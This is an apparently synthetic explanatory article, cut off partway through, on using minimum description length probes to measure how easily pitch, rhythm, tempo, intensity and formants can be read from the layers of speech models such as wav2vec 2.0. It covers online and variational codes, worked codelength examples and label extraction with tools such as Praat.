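# Minimum description length probes for finding which acoustic features a speech model encodes

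## Speech model layers, acoustic features and probes

A minimum description length (MDL) probe measures how easily a small classifier can read a property of speech, such as pitch, from the internal activity of a neural network. Suppose someone cuts a recording into words and labels each one high-pitched or low-pitched, depending on whether its pitch is above or below average. A speech model turns the same recording into long lists of numbers, with a new set at each layer, and the MDL probe tests how easily the classifier can tell high words from low ones using the numbers from one layer. The result is a codelength, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has that layer's output. A short codelength means that the classifier predicts the labels well and that it learned to do so from few examples or with a simple rule, whereas an ordinary classifier test measures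 only how well it predicts them.

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarizes it as the idea that the best explanation of a set of data is the shortest description of that data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) used the principle to build a test for text models. In *Learning De-identified Representations of Prosody from Raw Audio*, Weston, Lenain and colleagues (2021) applied the test to speech to find out which parts of prosody (the melody, loudness and timing of speech) their own model had learned. Researchers still use the method on text models, and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to phonological features. Few speech studies have used it since 2021, and much of the recent evidence about speech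 models comes from probes scored in other ways.

### From waveform to layers

A self-supervised speech model trains on audio without transcripts or other human labels. The standard example is *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). Its input is the raw waveform, a list of 16,000 pressure readings for each second of sound. An encoder made of seven convolutional blocks, which slide small filters along the signal, shortens this list in stages. The first block keeps one position in five and each of the other six keeps one in two, so the encoder produces one output for every 320 readings, or about one every 20 milliseconds. Each output is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and its 20-millisecond step is called a frame. The encoder computes each vector from a 25-millisecond window, so neighbouring windows overlap by about 5 milliseconds.

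The frame vectors then pass through a stack of Transformer blocks. Each block recomputes every frame's vector using all the other frames in the recording, so a vector from a later block can reflect sound from well outside its own 25 milliseconds. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 blocks and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 blocks and 1,024 numbers per vector. In probing studies, "layer" means the output of one of these blocks, and the convolutional encoder often counts as layer 0. A layer's representation of a stretch of audio is the vector it produces for that stretch.

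A 400-millisecond word yields about twenty vectors at every layer. To get a single vector for a longer stretch of speech, researchers usually average them, as Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) did for whole utterances in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*. Averaging keeps the general level of whatever the vectors carry but blurs its order in time, so a rise in pitch and a fall can produce similar averages.

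During training, wav2vec 2.0 has about half of its frames hidden, in spans that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden frame, the model must pick the correct content from a set that also contains 100 wrong candidates. The wrong candidates come from other hidden frames of the same utterance, so they share a speaker and a microphone with the right answer, and anything that stays constant through the utterance helps little in choosing. Pitch that changes from word to word could help, but the training task does not explicitly involve pitch or any other acoustic feature. Researchers therefore use probes to test whether the model learns to represent pitch.

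### Pitch, intensity, rhythm, tempo and formants

Speech scientists describe the voice as a source followed by a filter. The source is the vocal folds in the larynx, and the filter is the throat and mouth, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. *Rethinking the frequency code* explains that the speed at which the folds vibrate sets the fundamental frequency (F0), while the size and shape of the throat and mouth set their resonances, called formants. F0 and the formants can change independently. For example, someone who sings up a scale on one vowel raises F0 but leaves the formants roughly unchanged.

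F0, which listeners hear as pitch, is about 120 hertz (cycles per second) in men and about 200 in women (Cartei, Cowles and Reby, 2012, *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*). Any label of "high" or "low" pitch therefore needs a reference point. If the reference is the average of a mixed group of speakers, most words from women will be labelled high and most words from men low, so a classifier can do well by recognising the speaker's sex. If it is each speaker's own average, the classifier has to track how that speaker's pitch rises and falls.

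Formants sit much higher in the spectrum. For a plain tube, closed at the larynx and open at the lips, the frequency of formant number *i* is

F*i* = (2*i* − 1) *c* / 4*L*

where *c* is the speed of sound and *L* the length of the tube. With *c* at 35,000 centimetres per second and an average male tract of 18 centimetres, the first three formants come out at roughly 486, 1,458 and 2,431 hertz. Cartei and colleagues measured averages of 473, 1,620 and 2,609 hertz over nine vowels spoken by men, and 648, 1,925 and 2,917 hertz for women, whose tracts are about 3 centimetres shorter. A real tract is no plain tube, and the tongue and lips reshape it for every vowel. In a typical male voice the vowel of "see" has F1 near 240 hertz and F2 near 2,400, while an open "ah" can have F1 near 850 and F2 near 1,600.

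Formants are the main physical basis of timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness. Of the features in this section, only the formants F1, F2 and F3 belong to timbre. They carry information about both the speaker and the vowel, so a probe that predicts F1 well may be relying on either. Weston and colleagues count timbre as part of prosody and call the rest (pitch, rhythm and tempo) "non-timbral prosody". Speech synthesis researchers often define prosody more narrowly, as what remains after accounting for the speech sounds, the speaker's identity and the recording conditions. That definition would exclude most of timbre.

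Intensity is the physical strength of a sound, and listeners hear it as loudness. The usual unit is the decibel, which is logarithmic, so each increase of 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten. Ordinary conversation measures about 60 decibels, according to *Noise-Induced Hearing Loss*.

Rhythm is harder to describe with a single number. Physically, it is a slow rise and fall in the strength of the signal, traced by a curve called the amplitude envelope. The envelope fluctuates most strongly about three to five times a second, and *Assessment of rhythmic entrainment at multiple timescales in dyslexia* connects the upper end of that range with the syllable, whose average length is 200 milliseconds. Stress patterns are slower. *Language specificity in cortical tracking of speech rhythm* puts the foot, the unit that groups stressed and unstressed syllables in a language like English, at 2 to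 2.5 per second. The 2021 study did not measure these cycles directly. It classed intensity and the number of syllables as rhythm features, though they are only components of rhythm.

Tempo is the speed of speech, normally measured in syllables per second. *Multi-parametric analysis of speech timing in inter-talker identical twin pairs* (Cavalcanti, Eriksson and Barbosa, 2022) distinguishes speech rate, which includes pauses in the total time, from articulation rate, which excludes them. A speaker who produces 20 syllables in five seconds, including one second of silence, has a speech rate of 4 syllables per second and an articulation rate of 5. The 2021 grouping also includes the durations of single syllables and words under tempo.

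These timescales suggest where in a model to look for each feature. The 25-millisecond window of the wav2vec 2.0 encoder holds three full cycles of a 120-hertz voice and five of a 200-hertz voice, so one frame is in principle enough to determine the pitch. A syllable lasts about ten frames, so a single encoder output can't contain a syllable rate, which has to come from the Transformer blocks or from pooling many frames. Consistent with this, Chiu and colleagues, who scored their probes by accuracy, found that pitch was easiest to classify at layer 0 or 1 and tempo at layer 9 or above in all eleven models they tested.

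### Probes and their scores

A probe is a small model trained to predict a label from a representation. The speech model stays frozen, so training changes only the probe. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more nonlinear layers between the input and the output, and can find boundaries that a linear probe would miss.

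Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, ran an experiment very close to the high-or-low question, but they used frames instead of words and computed no codelengths. They took 9.6 hours of read English from 20 speakers, with reference F0 values from a laryngograph, which registers vocal fold vibration. They dropped the unvoiced frames, where the folds do not vibrate, and labelled every other frame high or low relative to that speaker's own median. Then they trained an MLP probe with 256 hidden units on each layer of wav2vec 2.0 and of HuBERT, which has the same architecture but a different training task, and tested it on six speakers who were not in the probe's training data. They measured performance by F1 score (unrelated to the first formant), which combines the share of positive predictions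 that are correct with the share of actual positives that the probe finds. At the end of training, all twelve layers of both models scored between about 0.80 and 0.86.

The best layer already reached about 0.74 after 100 of 650,000 training steps, when the models had learned hardly anything. So although the final scores seem to show clearly that every layer encodes the feature, a good part of the final score must come from what the architecture passes along and from what the probe itself can learn. Voita and Titov started from the same problem in text models, where probes often do about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, and about as well on random labels as on real ones.

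Accuracy is the share of labels that the probe gets right, and it depends on how common each label is. If nine words in ten are labelled low in pitch, a probe that always answers "low" scores 90 per cent without having learned anything about pitch. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on how common each label is. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen high word a higher score than a randomly chosen low word. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ordering.

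Unlike these two scores, the number of bits depends on how much probability the probe gives to the correct label. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to transmit. Without a probe, the labels for 1,000 words, half of them high, take 1,000 bits. If a probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the total drops to 152 bits. If it gives a correct label a probability of only 0.1, that label takes 3.3 bits, more than three times as many as with a coin-flip guess. The full codelength must also account for the probe, which the person receiving the labels does not have at the start.

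A probe can have a high AUC even when its predictions barely reduce the number of bits needed to encode the labels. If a probe gives every high word a 51 per cent chance of being high and every low word a 49 per cent chance, it ranks every pair correctly and its AUC is 1.0, but encoding each label still takes 0.97 bits. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) found a less extreme gap in language models that accept audio. For telling questions from statements by their intonation, AUC was 0.81 to 0.83, while the usable information was only 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of a possible 1. The comparison is imperfect because the AUC came from the language model's own output weights and the bits from a separate linear probe, on a corpus of just 430 clips. The bits also measured the reduction in uncertainty on held-out clips, without counting any bits for training the probe. Still, the AUC alone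 would have made the intonation signal look much stronger than it was.

### Three meanings of "encodes"

Probing papers often conclude that a layer "encodes" pitch, which can mean that the information is present, that it is easy to extract, or that the model uses it. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in interpreting probe scores. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that people take a good score as a sign of the quality of a representation, or of how readable or extractable its information is, and a poor score as a sign that the property is absent. It adds that the implications of a good score are less obvious.

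Presence is the weakest of these claims. Pitch is present in a layer if any procedure, however elaborate, could recover something about it from the layer's output. The raw waveform meets this condition, since pitch-tracking software computes F0 from it, and so would any layer from which the waveform could be rebuilt. The layers also have enough room that the model doesn't have to drop anything. In the smaller wav2vec 2.0, one second of sound enters as 16,000 numbers and comes out of each layer as 49 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 37,600 in total. We therefore learn very little about the model from finding that pitch is present in a layer.

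An MDL probe tries to measure how easily information can be extracted from a layer. Two layers can contain the same information about pitch but arrange it differently, so that a linear boundary separates high-pitched words from low-pitched ones in one layer but not in the other. Voita and Titov argue that a good representation must let a simple model predict the labels, as well as contain information about them. How easy the extraction is always depends on the probe, since an MLP may do well on a layer where a linear classifier fails.

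A codelength cannot show that a model uses a feature in its own behaviour, because the calculation involves only the representations, the labels and the probe. A layer may carry what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls "leftover" information, which no later step of the computation uses. Peng and Nuchged found something close to this in four audio-language models, tested in eleven combinations of model and task. In eight of the eleven, the late layers carried a strong signal of the intonation or emotion in a clip. In seven, the models nevertheless answered less well from the audio than from a transcript that described the intonation or emotion in words, and in one of those seven they did no better with the audio than with a transcript that lacked this description.

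To test directly whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the model's answer changes. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for emotion in speech. Replacing the part of the internal state that lines up with the model's output weights shifted its answers. Replacing emotion information outside that part had much less effect, although a probe could decode that information.

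## How a codelength is calculated

A codelength is the number of bits a message would take, which the researcher calculates without sending the message. By convention, the sender is Alice, who has both the representations and the labels, and the receiver is Bob, who has only the representations.

### Sending labels with a shared probe

Suppose first that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe. For each word, the probe gives every possible label a probability, and these probabilities determine the code. For example, if the probe gives a word's tempo a 1/2 chance of being "slow" and a 1/4 chance each of being "medium" or "fast", Alice can use 0 for slow, 10 for medium and 11 for fast. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where each one ends.

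The codeword 0 uses up half of all possible messages, because no other codeword may now start with 0. Each two-bit codeword uses up a quarter. A codeword of *l* bits uses up a share of 2⁻ˡ, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, a limit known as the Kraft inequality. Probabilities also add up to 1, so Alice can give each label a share equal to its probability *p*. Solving 2⁻ˡ = *p* gives *l* = −log₂ *p*, the codelength given earlier. Grünwald and Roos point out that every code also implies a set of probabilities. Alice therefore cannot shorten one label's codeword without lengthening another's.

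With only two labels, each codeword must be at least one bit long, however confident the probe is. Encoding the whole sequence of labels as a single message avoids this limit. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains that the ideal lengths need not be whole numbers, and that arithmetic coding gets close to them with a small overhead. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, put this overhead at no more than one bit for an entire dataset and ignore it.

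The cost of all *n* labels is then the sum

*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is the representation of word *i* and *yᵢ* its label. This is the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise during training, so an ordinary probe already trains to shorten the message. Two details of software can trip up someone who computes it. Most libraries report the average loss per label, whereas a codelength is the total. They also use natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. A reported loss of 0.277 therefore means 0.40 bits per label.

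Two baseline codes don't use the model's representations. The uniform code gives each of *K* classes the same probability, so every label takes log₂ *K* bits. The class-prior code uses only the frequency of each class, and its average length per label is the entropy of the labels, *H*(*y*). With two equally common classes, both codes take 1 bit per label. If only one word in ten has high pitch, the class-prior code takes 0.47 bits per label, or 469 bits for 1,000 words. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength achieved, so the class-prior code reaches a compression of 2.1 on these labels without any information from the speech.

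### The online code

In reality Bob does not have the probe, and he cannot train one without labels. Alice could send him the weights first and then the labels, which is called a two-part code. But a linear probe on a 768-number representation has 769 weights, including its threshold. At the standard 32 bits per weight, sending them takes 24,608 bits, while sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000. Blier and Ollivier make the same calculation for a network with a million weights, which needs 32 million bits, about 200 times the length of the uniform code for the image dataset they were trying to compress.

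The online code gets around this by never sending the weights. Its other name, the prequential code, is short for "predictive sequential". It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on an order for the words, the form of the probe, the training algorithm (including when to stop) and the random seed.
2. Alice sends the labels of a small first block with the uniform code.
3. Both of them train a probe on that block. They have the same data, algorithm and seed, so they end up with identical weights.
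4. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the labels of the next block, and Bob decodes them with his own copy.
5. Both train again on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no labels remain.

The total is

*L*(online) = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pₛ*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block. The sum runs over all later labels, and *pₛ* is the probe trained on every block before the one that contains label *i*. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the probe as implicitly communicated, since Bob can rebuild it at each step from labels he has already received.

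Each label after the first block is therefore predicted by a probe that has never trained on it. Grünwald and Roos compare the procedure to cross-validation that only moves forward through the data. It needs no separate test set, but any held-out labels used to decide when to stop training must be ones Bob already has. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) follow this rule in the block-wise method of *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* by holding out a tenth of the data already sent.

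The usual schedule comes from Voita and Titov. The first block ends at 0.1 per cent of the dataset, and each later block ends about twice as far along as the one before (0.2 per cent, 0.4 per cent and so on), up to 50 and 100 per cent. These eleven blocks require ten probes. The probes' training sets add up to almost exactly 100 per cent of the data, so the whole calculation needs about as much training as one ordinary probe. The last probe is trained on half of the data and encodes the labels of the other half, and its quality has the largest influence on the total.

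The percentages suit large datasets. Voita and Titov's main dataset had 950,028 labelled words, so the first block held about 950. With 1,000 words, it would hold only one. A probe trained on one high-pitched word has seen no low-pitched ones and may be far too confident. If it gives a correct label a probability of 0.01, encoding that label takes 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit under the uniform code. A larger first block therefore works better for a small speech corpus. Blier and Ollivier set their block sizes in absolute numbers, starting from 8 or 10 images and doubling each time. By contrast, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) defines its score for text models one label at a time and reports average bits per label.

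Even with sensible blocks, overconfident early predictions can keep the total codelength high after the predictions improve. In one of Blier and Ollivier's image experiments, the codelength per label dropped below that of the uniform code after 1,000 images, but the running total took 5,000 images to do so. They call this the catch-up phenomenon. Their remedy was to let Alice pick the best of several models for each block and tell Bob which one, which adds very few bits. It cut the codelength for that dataset from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits (thousands of bits). Bornschein and colleagues instead soften the predictions with a single adjustable number. They also update the network continuously, replaying old examples, instead of waiting for the next block. With these and other changes to the training, they reached the equivalent of about 31.9 kilobits on the same images.

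An online codelength is an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible message, and better probe training can lower it even when the representations don't change. A comparison between two layers therefore means little unless the word order, blocks, probe and training settings all match.

### Two layers with the same final loss

This example compares two layers, A and B, on 1,000 words, half of them high in pitch. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode for either layer. The remaining words come in blocks of 100, 200 and 600, and the probes improve as follows.

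| Words | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, bits in block | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, bits in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.98 | 98 |
| 201–400 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.40 | 240 | 0.40 | 240 |
| Total | | 510 | | 598 |

The uniform code takes 1,000 bits, so the compression is 1,000 / 510 = 1.96 for layer A and 1,000 / 598 = 1.67 for layer B. By the last block, both probes average 0.40 bits per label, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.76 for the correct answer. A researcher who trained one probe per layer on the first 400 words and compared their loss on the rest would find no difference between the layers. The 88-bit difference in codelength comes entirely from the second and third blocks, where the probe on layer B still needed more examples. After training on 100 words, that probe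 averaged 0.98 bits per label, barely better than guessing.

These compression figures also depend on the size of the dataset. If the researcher adds 10,000 words and both layers stay at 0.40 bits per label, the totals rise to 4,510 and 4,598 bits, and compression becomes 2.44 and 2.39. The gap is still 88 bits, but the two ratios are now nearly equal. More data would push both towards 2.5. The same layer can therefore have a compression of 1.96 on a small corpus and 2.44 on a large one.

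Bornschein and colleagues produced a case of this kind with images. They overlaid three handwritten digits, coloured red, green and blue, and the label was always the red digit. One network saw only the red channel, a second saw red and green, and a third saw all three. After training on 100,000 examples, the networks' results on held-out images did not clearly favour any of them. The online codelength, however, was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter for the red-only network. Most of that difference arose during the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits. The experiment did not involve speech, but a probe could face a similar problem with a speech layer that mixes pitch with speaker and vowel information.

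### Label cost and model cost

An online codelength is a single number, but researchers often split it in two. They train one more probe on the whole dataset and compute the cross-entropy of all the labels under it. This is the label cost, the number of bits Alice would need if Bob had the finished probe from the start. The rest of the online codelength is the model cost:

model cost = *L*(online) − *L*(final probe)

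Suppose that in the example the final probe for each layer also needs 0.40 bits per label. The labels then take 400 bits for each layer, and the model takes 110 bits for A and 198 for B. We can also get the 110 bits from the table by multiplying the number of labels in each block by the block's excess over 0.40 bits per label, then adding the results: 100 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.30 + 200 × 0.10. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the model's codelength this way, as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss, so a model counts as simple if training finds it quickly.

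The split depends on which data is used to calculate the final loss. Blier and Ollivier use the training labels, while *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the same subtraction to language models and other networks, estimates the final loss on held-out data. The two losses may be close for a linear probe with plenty of examples, but a large multi-layer perceptron can memorise its training labels. If its training loss on layer A falls to 0.05 bits per label, the label cost drops to 50 bits and the model cost rises to 460. The total is still 510 bits, so the total is safer to compare across studies than either of its parts.

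It is also unclear whether the remainder measures the size of the probe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, observe that every bit of an online message encodes a label and none is set aside for weights. They call the usual interpretation heuristic, but prove a version of it. They show that, on average, the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the range of weights that the same training would have produced from other possible labels.

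The proof needs a condition that holds, roughly speaking, when the model fits its training labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels could have led to the same weights. Yang and colleagues cannot check this condition directly for real networks. When they trained 99 image networks on a dataset with 100 classes, three had a negative model cost, which makes no sense as a length. All three had fitted their training data badly, with accuracy below 25 per cent. A linear probe for a feature that is hard to read from a layer may also fit badly, and the theorem then gives no reason to treat its model cost as the size of anything. The difference can still be read more simply as the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels while the probe was learning.

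### The variational code

The variational code does send the weights, but much more cheaply than at 32 bits each. Most of those bits are wasted, because a probe usually predicts just as well if its weights are slightly off. The code therefore replaces each weight with a probability distribution, which is narrow where the exact value matters and wide where it does not. Its length is

*L*(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, θ) ]

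Here θ stands for the weights. The prior α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on before they see any labels, and β is the distribution Alice learns by training. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from α to β, which measures in bits how much training moved and narrowed the distribution. This is the model's codelength, which the formula includes explicitly. The second term is the codelength of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β.

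Suppose a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight's distribution still equals the prior after training, its KL term is 0 bits and it contributes nothing specific to the predictions. If training moves the mean to 1 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.1, the KL term is 3.3 bits. Narrowing the standard deviation further to 0.01 raises the KL term to 6.6 bits. Each tenfold reduction in standard deviation adds about 3.3 bits, which is worthwhile only if it shortens the code for the labels by at least that much. In an online article about the method, Voita (2020) explains that a strong regularity needs only a small probe in which few weights require high precision.

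The bits-back argument explains how a weight can add nothing to the codelength. Alice picks the weights at random from β, using random bits taken from another message that she wants to send anyway. She then sends the weights with a code based on α, which takes many bits. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can work out β for himself, and from β and the weights he can recover the bits that Alice used to choose them. These bits are part of the other message, so we subtract them from the number of bits used to send the weights. On average, the difference is exactly the KL term.

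Alice and Bob must fix the prior in advance, since a prior tailored to the labels would carry information about them that the codelength doesn't count. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes an adaptive version in which Alice first sends the prior's settings and includes the bits needed to send them in the total. This makes little difference for a prior with only a few settings.

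A researcher replaces the probe's layers with versions that store distributions, and uses the formula above as the training loss. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole units. They started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers. For part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) on the best layer of their text model, training left 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second. The online code doesn't show how many units the probe needs, but it is easier to set up because it works with any standard probe and loss.

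### The limit set by mutual information

Neither code can save more bits than the representations allow. Mutual information, *I*(*y*; *x*), is the average number of bits by which knowing the representation *x* reduces uncertainty about the label *y*. Blier and Ollivier state the limit per label, for data that come from some true joint distribution of representations and labels:

*H*(*y*) − E[*L*(*y* | *x*)] ≤ *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* | *x*) = *I*(*y*; *x*)

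The left-hand side is the expected saving over the class-prior code. The inequality holds because no code can use fewer bits on average than *H*(*y* | *x*), the uncertainty that remains once *x* is known. Equality would require a code that used the true probabilities from the first label on.

In the example, layer A saves 0.49 bits per label and layer B saves 0.40. If other sets of 1,000 words would give similar savings, the mutual information is at least 0.49 bits for A and 0.40 for B. But in the last block, a probe trained on only 400 words encoded new labels at 0.40 bits each on both layers, saving 0.60 bits per label, so both layers must carry at least about that much information about pitch. The shorter code for A is compatible with the two layers carrying equal information, or even with B carrying more. Voita and Titov treat high mutual information as necessary but not sufficient for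 good compression.

The limit also means that memorising random labels is very unlikely to shorten the code by much. If someone labels 1,000 words by tossing a coin, Blier and Ollivier's result implies that the labels will take at least 989 bits with a probability above 99.9 per cent. They tested this by giving handwritten digits random labels. Their network could fit such labels with ordinary training, but the variational codelength settled at that of the uniform code, and the weights retained no information. With the true labels, the codelength was well below that of the uniform code, and the weights accounted for about half of the total.

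### Do the two codes agree?

Both codes estimate the same ideal quantity, but Blier and Ollivier found a large gap between them on two image datasets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs). The uniform code takes 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 for CIFAR-10. Voita and Titov later found a much smaller gap for part-of-speech labels on the three layers of ELMo, a text model from 2018.

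| Labels | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 22.2 or 24.1 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 89.0 | 45.3 |
| Part of speech, ELMo layer 0 | 163 | 173 |
| Part of speech, ELMo layer 1 | 85 | 96 |
| Part of speech, ELMo layer 2 | 103 | 115 |

(Blier and Ollivier give two different variational figures for MNIST. They also define the compression ratio the other way up, so that lower is better. Their 0.54 and 0.27 for CIFAR-10 correspond to compressions of about 1.9 and 3.7.)

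The variational code was at least five times as long as the online code for MNIST images and twice as long for CIFAR-10 images. For the text labels, it was 6 to 11 per cent shorter, and the two codes ranked the layers in the same order.

Blier and Ollivier suggest several reasons for the gap. The variational codelength is an upper limit on the length of an ideal Bayesian code, and exceeds it by exactly the mismatch between β and the correct posterior distribution of the weights. They used bell curves that treat every weight as independent, which may suit a deep network poorly, and the optimisation may not have found even the best of those curves. The ideal Bayesian code may also be longer than the online code. They doubt that the choice of prior caused the gap, because they tried several with similar results. The comparison is further complicated because they reported the best network for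 each code separately. The networks with the best variational codes were small and classified poorly, with an accuracy of at most 67 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 93 per cent for the network with the best online code.

Voita and Titov call the agreement in their own results surprising and speculate that the particular variational method explains the earlier result. Model size probably doesn't explain it, since their probe started with about two million weights, more than the small networks that gave Blier and Ollivier their best variational codes. A more likely factor is that a probe works on representations from a trained model, where much of the structure is already in place, while the image networks had to learn everything from pixels. Nobody has separated the effect of this difference from that of the variational method in these experiments.

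The two codes also agree less on text than the part-of-speech figures suggest. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov computed both codes for seven tasks. In five of them, both codes were shortest on the same layer. In the other two, naming entities and classifying relations, the variational code was shortest on layer 1 and the online code on layer 2. The online margins were tiny, 26 against 27 kilobits for entities and 8.6 against 8.8 for relations, so they are weak evidence of a real conflict. But the relation task also had the largest relative gap between the codes for the trained model, with 11.5 kilobits for the variational code and 15.9 for the online code on layer 0. Its dataset was by far the smallest, with 6,851 labels in 19 classes, so the usual schedule trained the first probe on about seven examples. Those examples cannot have included most of the classes, which may well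 have inflated the online code.

Speech corpora with labels for acoustic features are often small as well, though a two-way label such as high or low pitch is much easier to learn from a few examples than a label with 19 classes. Neither comparison used audio. A cautious speech study would compare layers only within one code, and compute the other code as a check wherever codelength differences of a few per cent decide the ranking.

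## Turning pitch, rhythm, tempo and formants into labels

A probe needs one label for each representation, but few speech corpora come with labels for pitch or tempo, so researchers make them with software. They locate the words in a recording, measure the feature, reduce the measurements to one value per word, frame or utterance, and turn that value into a class. Most mistakes in this process lengthen the code, but some shorten it by replacing the intended label with one that is easier to predict.

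### Finding the words

A forced aligner uses a recording and its transcript to find when each word and speech sound begins and ends. The most widely used is the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA), which Weston and colleagues ran on most of their data. It combines a dictionary, which lists the sounds to expect in each word, with an acoustic model, which scores how well a stretch of audio matches each sound. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, report mean boundary errors below 15 milliseconds on four datasets in English, Japanese and Korean. *FuseAlign* (2026) cites 19 to 25 milliseconds for word boundaries on two English corpora. MFA is less accurate on telephone speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, measured an error of 36.5 milliseconds for MFA on landline calls and 16.0 for a new aligner trained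 on hand-placed boundaries.

These errors amount to one or two frames of wav2vec 2.0. They hardly affect the average pitch of a 400-millisecond word, but they do change its measured duration. If both boundaries of a 200-millisecond word are off by 36.5 milliseconds in opposite directions, the measured duration is 127 or 273 milliseconds. Some aligners also err consistently in one direction. Zolkepli found that aligners built on CTC, a common type of speech recogniser, start words late because they assign most of the frames inside a word to a blank symbol. A constant delay doesn't change how words rank by duration, but it cuts the first consonant out of the audio the researcher analyses.

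### Pitch and intensity

Praat, a free program for phonetics, finds pitch by autocorrelation. A voiced sound repeats with every cycle of the vocal folds, so a copy of the wave shifted by one cycle matches the original. If the best match comes at a shift of 10 milliseconds, F0 is 100 hertz. With its standard settings, the method in Praat's *pitch analysis by raw autocorrelation* works as follows:

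1. Every 10 milliseconds, the program cuts out a window three times as long as the longest cycle it is looking for. The lowest pitch it accepts is 75 hertz, which makes the window 40 milliseconds long.
2. It computes how well the wave matches itself at each shift, and corrects for the fading edges of the window, which would otherwise weaken the matches at long shifts.
3. It keeps about 15 candidates for each moment, up to 600 hertz. One of them is "unvoiced".
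4. It picks the cheapest path through the candidates over time. Large jumps in pitch and switches between voiced and unvoiced make a path more expensive.

The typical mistake in estimating pitch is an octave error. A wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds also repeats every 10, so a little background noise can cause a 200-hertz voice to be measured as 100. Estimates can also be too high when a formant strengthens one harmonic, a multiple of F0. For example, a 150-hertz voice with F1 at 450 hertz may be measured as 450. Since 2023, Praat's *how to choose a pitch analysis method* has recommended filtering out the higher frequencies first. This cut large errors by a factor of more than three on a database that used electrical recordings of the vocal folds as a reference. The 2021 prosody study predates this change.

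Pitch is harder to measure in rough voices because their cycles can alternate in shape, so the full pattern repeats only every second or third cycle. In *Comparison of fundamental frequency estimators with subharmonic voice signals* (2025), Praat's path search removed 74 per cent of the errors, but most of the remaining errors were still estimates that were too low. The search failed on recordings where most of the speech had this alternating pattern.

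Octave errors appear as pitch that suddenly halves or doubles between neighbouring frames, or as a second peak at half the usual pitch in a speaker's histogram. Taking the median pitch over each word reduces their effect. Suppose a word has ten voiced frames at 210 hertz and the tracker reports three of them as 105. The mean falls to 178.5 hertz, which would count as low for a speaker who averages 200, while the median stays at 210.

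The remaining label errors limit compression. If 5 per cent of two-way labels are wrong at random, even a probe given the true pitch needs 0.29 bits per label, so compression cannot exceed about 3.5. Octave errors, however, cluster in creaky or noisy speech. A probe that detects creak can learn to predict them, so part of its score may come from voice quality.

Reference recordings also need checking. In *SwiftF0*, Nieradzik (2025) notes that software must still extract pitch from a laryngograph's raw signal, and discarded about 347 files, or 7.4 per cent of one laryngograph corpus, because of visible artefacts.

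Intensity is simpler to measure. It is the average power over a short window, converted to decibels. It also depends on the recording, since a microphone twice as far away picks up about 6 decibels less in an open space. If the threshold is the average of a whole corpus, a probe can do well by detecting the recording conditions. Setting a separate threshold for each recording avoids this.

### Syllables, rate and rhythm

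Speech rate and articulation rate both need a syllable count. *Automatic measurement of speech rate in spoken Dutch* (de Jong and Wempe, 2007) describes a widely used Praat script that counts syllables without a transcript. The script finds intensity peaks above the file's median intensity, keeps those that follow a dip of at least 2 decibels (4 in filtered recordings), and drops the unvoiced ones. The remaining peaks should be the vowels.

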